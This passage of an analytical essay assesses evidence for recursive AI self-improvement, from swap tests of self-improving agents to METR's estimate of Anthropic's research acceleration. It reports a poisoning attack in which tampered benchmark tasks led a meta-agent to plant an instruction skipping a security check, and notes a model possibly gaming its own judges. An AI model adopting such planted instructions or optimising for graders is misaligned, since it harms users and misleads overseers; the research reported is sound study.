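The score û measures how much an improver improves other programs. The assumption is that a program good at improving others will also be good at improving itself. The language model's weights never change, so any progress must come from changes to the program around it.

The researchers tested the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same solutions. The self-improved version did better than the original with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, probably because the language model writes every new improver and a weak model's edits are more likely to do harm than good. This suggests that this kind of loop needs a fairly capable model to start. Similarly, a small judge model could not learn from its own verdicts on logic puzzles.

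### MetaRSI

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent result. Its system improves a 35-billion-parameter model by making training data, editing the software around the model, and training the weights. The improver decides which of these to do next and how to look for changes. After each round, another component reads the full record of what worked and rewrites the improver's instructions. The model being improved performs all these roles itself, and the only outside signal comes from program tests and answer keys.

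In the first round, the original improver raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then gave one copy of the resulting system to the original improver and another to the rewritten improver, with the same budget for each. On held-out tasks, the original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 points on tasks in a computer terminal, 1.7 on software repair, 2.6 on science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics.

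This is good evidence because the two copies were identical, so an easier starting point can't explain the difference. The figures are averages over five seeds, and their reliability depends on how much the gains vary between seeds. If the two branches varied independently, the difference of 2.3 points would be 3.6 standard errors with a standard deviation of one point, but only 1.8 with a standard deviation of two.

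The rewritten improver had also learned from a full round on the same model and the same kinds of task. It may have become better at improving systems in general, or it may have learned what works on this model. Running both improvers on a different model, with different tasks, would help show which happened.

### Two narrower tests

*Sivia* (2026) describes a system that learns to draw visual overviews. An updater revises the system's written drawing instructions, called a skill, using findings about earlier drawings. The updater also changes with experience. In the swap test, the original and learned updaters each revised the same skill using the same findings. The learned updater's version scored 91.5% for accuracy and the original updater's version 81.6%, a difference of 9.9 points (95% interval 6.5 to 13.4). The learned updater's version did better in 34 task families, equally well in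 nine and worse in five. Its drawings had 47 incorrect relations, compared with 104 for the original updater's version.

Both updaters received the same findings, so the test measures how well each turns findings into better instructions, not how well the system diagnoses its own failures. The interval reflects variation between task families. Chen and colleagues found no audited reruns of the whole loop, so another run might learn a worse updater. *Sivia* also compares the changing updater with a frozen one over a full run. The changing updater led 93.5% to 84.2%, so the two test designs led to similar conclusions in this case.

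*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes MASS, a method in which one language model performs tasks, judges the results and rewrites the plan for how several copies of it work together. The model then trains on records of their joint work. In the swap test, which swapped model weights rather than code or instructions, the models from before and after training each optimised such plans for the same tasks, and the trained model did better.

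The evidence from MASS is weaker because of how the results were graded. One of its two external judges is the same model that wrote the synthetic tasks, and the judges' scores rose while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. Part of the gain may be that the trained model became better at producing work that these judges score highly.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a longer and more demanding swap test on AIDE², the loop that rewrites a research agent's code. They argue that self-improvement can speed up only if the new agent runs the loop better than the agent that produced it. They call this comparison an ignition test.

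Two agents were compared as improvers of the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run. One was the step-47 agent itself, and the other was Weco's production agent, which had proposed the changes in the main run. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent.

The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. That would make the evolved agent about twice as fast, but three runs of each agent are too few to establish the difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse in this role.

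The test compares the evolved agent with the best improver available, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to let the agent run the improvement loop. But neither side used the stripped-down agent from the start of the main run as its improver, so the test can't show whether the run's 47 steps made the agent a better improver. The agent might have improved a great deal and still only matched an improver that took two years of human engineering.

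The final grades are the same scores the loop used for selection, so luck inflates them. Each side tried the same number of changes, so the inflation should be about equal and mostly cancel in the comparison. But without outside benchmarks, the test can't show which side's gains would carry over to new tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several better-known systems rely on comparisons that don't test whether the improved system is a better improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions, and any of them can become the parent of a new one. In the published results collected in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), its score on a software-repair benchmark rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, while the language model inside stayed the same.

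In a control run, the original agent made all the edits, rather than the evolving agents. The control run reached 39% on software repair, compared with 50% for the full system. On a set of 50 programming exercises, it reached 28% compared with 38%, a difference of five exercises. Of the agents generated by the full system, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control.

These results suggest that letting the agent edit itself was worthwhile over the run. They don't show that a late agent is a better editor than the first one, because the late agents were editing different code. After 20 rounds, the code might have better tools and clearer error messages, which would make it easier for any agent to change without breaking it. A swap test would control for this by having the first and last agents each edit a copy of the same third agent. The procedure that manages the archive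 and picks the parents was fixed, so the experiments can't show improvement in it.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The system therefore chooses which agent to develop further by how well that agent's descendants perform, a measure called clade-level metaproductivity.

Suppose agent X scores 40% and its descendants average 55%, while agent Y scores 50% and its descendants average 52%. A loop that selected agents only by their own scores would continue from Y, although X's descendants have done better on average. The descendants' average score is therefore useful for guiding a search.

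But as evidence about improvers, it has the same problem as the score curve. X's descendants begin with X's code, so they may do well because X is a good editor or because X is easy to improve. If X and Y each edited a copy of Y and X's version performed better, that would be evidence that X is the better editor.

### Hyperagents

Hyperagents, one of the loops in the game experiments described earlier, has a task agent and a meta-agent that can edit both the task agent and itself. The paper compares runs where the meta-agent can edit itself with runs where it is frozen, which measures the value of self-editing.

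They also moved an evolved system to a new domain. This looks more like a swap test, but they moved the task agent along with the meta-agent, so the new runs did not start from the same system as their controls. The evolved task agent may contain useful code or instructions that give the new runs a head start.

Pu and colleagues describe an experimental attack on Hyperagents in which tampered benchmark tasks led the meta-agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later agents kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean ones. Useful inherited instructions could persist in the same way and would make the system look like a better improver.

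### Compounding

Researchers would test for compounding, a growing advantage for the improver, by saving the improvers from successive rounds and running each on the same starting systems with the same budget. If the original improver produces a gain of 5 points and the next three produce gains of 7, 9 and 11, the advantage over the original grows by two points each round. If the next three instead produce gains of 7, 10 and 14, each new improver adds more than the last. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which quantity they claim is growing.

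Tan and colleagues continued both branches of MetaRSI to a fifth round, and both slowed down. The gain per round fell from 4.9 points to 0.7 with the original improver and from 7.2 to 1.4 with the one that kept being rewritten. The longer runs may still look like compounding because the gap between the branches widened every round, from 2.3 points to 5.5.

The difference between the two improvers' gains in a single round shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, while the ratio rose from about 1.5 to 2. Neither trend shows whether the rewritten improver's advantage grew, because the branches contained different systems after the second round. The rewritten improver was working on a better system, which probably had less left to improve. Starting both improvers from the same system at each later round would show whether the advantage did grow.

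At least three studies have tested several improvers from the same starting point. STOP did so for each of its rounds. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) applied the improvers from three successive rounds to the same seed model, and RSIFlow applied the meta-agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the proposed method did better in the latter two studies, but neither study stated that the budgets matched, so differences in computation may explain some of the gain.

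### How many reruns it takes

The chief obstacle to all these tests is that two runs with the same improver can end with quite different systems. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gain between such runs, and d the true advantage of the later improver. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% significance level, each improver needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/d)² runs.

Compounding is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. With three successive improvers, researchers have to estimate

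[g(s, I₂) − g(s, I₁)] − [g(s, I₁) − g(s, I₀)].

This estimate counts the middle improver's result twice, so its variance is 6σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n for a simple swap test. Detecting an effect of the same size therefore takes three times as many runs per improver.

| Size of the effect | Runs per improver to detect an advantage | Runs per improver to detect growth in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
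| 2σ | 4 | 12 |
| σ | 16 | 47 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 188 |
| σ/4 | 251 | 753 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, because σ is uncertain when estimated from few runs. With three runs per side, as in the ignition test, the advantage would have to be about 3σ to be detected reliably. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, that would be a difference of about 0.03, or two fifths of the entire rise in AIDE²'s main run.

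Detecting an advantage of σ/2 would take 126 runs of 50 steps, or 6,300 proposals. The main run took eight days to produce 99 proposals, so at that pace the test would take about 500 days if the runs were done one after another. Running them in parallel would be faster but would not reduce the cost. Srikanth and colleagues also note that each run's final agent would need testing on outside benchmarks, which they considered too expensive.

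Shorter tests take much less compute. *Sivia* used a different updater for just one revision and repeated the comparison across 48 task families, which gave a fairly precise answer. AIDE² could similarly let each improver make one edit to each of many saved agents. Starting both improvers from the same set of agents would also cancel out differences in how easy those agents are to improve. But results from one edit may be a poor predictor of results over a long run. An improver that makes safe, small repairs could do better on every short test but worse over a long run than one whose changes help only after several more edits.

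### What the better improver cost

A swap test gives both improvers the same budget but doesn't count the resources used to make the later one. Tan and colleagues record the resources used to rewrite the improver separately. Their branch with rewriting reached a total gain of 20 points after 2.5 rounds, while the branch without it took 4.0. Rewriting was therefore worthwhile for reaching that level if all of it used fewer resources than 1.5 rounds of ordinary improvement. Over a single round it might well not have been, because the resources are used up front and the advantage builds up with use.

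Another question is what produced the better improver. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) say that recursion requires both that what a system retains from earlier improvements makes its next revision better, and that the improved improver then helps produce its own next improvement. They found no study of physical robots that isolated gains from recursion, and they propose a two-round experiment to look for them.

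MetaRSI has good evidence for the first link. The second link is less clear, because the component that rewrites the improver is never revised. If that component can find only a limited number of useful rewrites, the improver will stop getting better once they run out.

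## AI-assisted laboratories as a larger loop

Laboratories that use their models to build successors are the largest self-improvement loops in operation. Developing a new model is one round of the loop. Unlike MetaRSI, these loops have no fixed part, because the laboratory's staff can revise every step, including how they decide what to revise.

These loops also take in far more from outside than the others. People choose the goals and judge the results, and the laboratory keeps hiring more people, buying more compute, and collecting new data from users and contractors. Customers and investors pay for all of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute.

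A laboratory therefore can't pass a test of closed improvement, and nobody can rerun its history without the AI. It can still provide evidence on the narrower question of whether AI's work speeds up AI progress.

### The laboratories' own figures

Claude, Anthropic's model, now writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges, and Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. Fortune (2026) takes these figures from *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

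Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent AI evaluator METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise would mean that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This held under every economic model Kwa considered. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt that the new code is as good.

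Citing the same essay, Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks its newest model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But even with faster training code, a laboratory still has to decide what to train. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody has audited these figures, which appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

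Surveying the staff is not much better. METR (2026) concluded that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such things accurately.

Experiments with measured outcomes are more informative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that AI can do useful research when the target is clear. However, the agents were not improving their own successors, and someone had already decided which failures to work on. Choosing a research project is a separate skill, and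 even the best model barely beat chance at it on TASTE.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first could reach 90% without making progress much faster if the remaining 10% of the work limits the overall pace.

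### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the pace of progress and how much AI is speeding up research and development at the company. The team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the workload at roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

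Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on material it could not show.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

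The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

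Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier figures, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. Scores from newer, unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

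METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Its interviews support both AI and other factors as explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

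The rise in the index is therefore fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup. A wave of hiring or a productive new training method could produce the same rise. METR may have had good reasons for attributing the speedup to AI, but outsiders can't check them.

METR's disclosures also affect how far to trust its judgement. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

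Anthropic's own estimate was only a little lower. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called more than twofold plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

### From faster researchers to faster models

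Anthropic's staff report a much larger speed-up than this. In informal emoji polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress could both be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation measures capability as effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

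Researchers improve only the methods. Suppose better methods and more computation each accounted for half of the earlier growth, and computation keeps growing at the same rate. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of growth, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Better methods require compute as well as labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. If progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, improving methods three times as fast with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

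This agrees well with the polls, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. Under the same assumptions, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress implies 2.6 to 25 times the labour.

It also holds experimental compute to its old growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became several times faster would have a strong incentive to give them correspondingly more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle how large that share is, because experiments also use compute.

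A rough version of the argument uses the model Tadepalli borrows, in which progress on methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If labour and compute both quadruple, progress is four times as fast. Quadrupling labour alone would have made it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute, which came from outside the loop, supplies the rest. AI can still be said to have caused the whole increase, in the sense that the company bought the compute because AI had made it more useful.

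### A speed-up or a runaway

A laboratory can double its pace once and then continue at the new pace, or slow down again. In a runaway, each improvement makes the next one come faster. A standard model of growth through research separates these cases:

g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β).

Here A is capability, for example effective compute, and g is its growth rate. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as capability rises.

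If AI makes research effort four times as large and then helps no further, the rate of progress immediately doubles when λ = 0.5. But A then rises faster, so A^(−β) falls faster, and the growth rate drifts back towards its old level unless effort also grows faster. This speed-up would not be a runaway, but for a while it would produce benchmark scores much like those METR found.

A runaway requires improvements in AI to keep supplying more research effort. If R grows in proportion to A, then g scales as A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a constant exponential rate if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

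The table shows how many months each doubling of capability takes when the first takes 12. The values of λ and β are invented. In the last row, AI supplies only the labour, with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, and experimental compute stays fixed.

| Case | First | Second | Third | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 78.0 |
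| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, fixed compute | 12 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 14.2 | 17.4 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 19% less time than the previous one, and ten doublings take under five years. If this continued, capability would become infinite after 64 months, so the model must stop applying before then. In the second case, ten doublings take 30 years.

The third case has the same λ and β as the first, but the exponent on labour's contribution to growth is only 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, below β. A shortage of compute is therefore enough to turn a runaway into a gradual slowdown, even though AI labour keeps growing in proportion to capability.

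That result depends on how much effective labour each gain in capability adds. If doubling capability quadrupled effective labour, the exponent would be 0.88 and progress would accelerate again, even with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the link from capability to research labour is much stronger than it seemed before METR's assessment. Davidson finds smaller changes in the links from labour to total research effort and from effort to further capability.

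Compute could also impose a firmer limit than this model allows. Suppose researchers' work takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes the other 40%. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the project finishes 1/(0.4 + 0.6/12) = 2.2 times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast. A laboratory in this position would report a large speed-up shortly before the speed-up stopped growing.

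Davidson argues that a twofold acceleration without a matching acceleration in compute rules out the strictest bottleneck views, which hold that extra labour makes little difference by itself. A bottleneck could still appear somewhat later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be important evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

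To determine whether λ exceeds β, researchers would need to measure the pace at several successive levels of capability, and to separate the effect of AI labour from that of extra compute, staff and data. A single comparison of two periods is not enough, and a laboratory's ordinary records mix these effects together.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to AI development without causing runaway progress. He expects large gains from AI assistance but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

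One source of friction is that AI is best at automating narrow research. An agent can lower a single error rate, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance.

Extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and almost nobody could for 300. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People will continue to decide which projects get expensive compute, however good the models become.

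METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is compatible with Lambert's argument, because Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress. It is stronger evidence against the view that friction would prevent any substantial acceleration. Lambert's argument also assumes that people will keep supplying the judgement, so it weakens if models learn to choose and combine research ideas themselves.

Recent tests suggest that AI models do not yet match skilled people at research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts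 and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious weakness in a loop where models judge one another's research.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. This gap is a reason to be cautious about METR's main measure, a version of the same index. But Epoch's work differs from building models, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save that employee a great deal of time.

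### Forecasts that the loop will close

Several people at the laboratories expect AI to take over the remaining human part of the work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60% probability that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. That would mean a system able to build its own successor. Anthropic's essay, which Clark co-wrote, is more cautious. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up engineering while people stay in control of model research. OpenAI has written that it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems.

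These forecasters know more than outsiders about what their models can do. They also work for companies whose value depends partly on such expectations, although Clark describes reaching the conclusion reluctantly.

Some outside forecasters now expect the change sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's figures, that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

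Such a forecast does not depend on runaway improvement. One of their methods extends the recent rate of improvement in research judgement in a straight line and still gives a date before the end of 2027. Another, based on staff estimates of their own speed-up, gives mid-2028. Both assume that the recent trend will continue in the parts of research that models currently do worst.

Full automation would also leave the question of λ and β open. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI, gain a large speed-up and then find each further improvement harder than the last. Davidson thinks a runaway may or may not follow automation, and expects progress to be two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.
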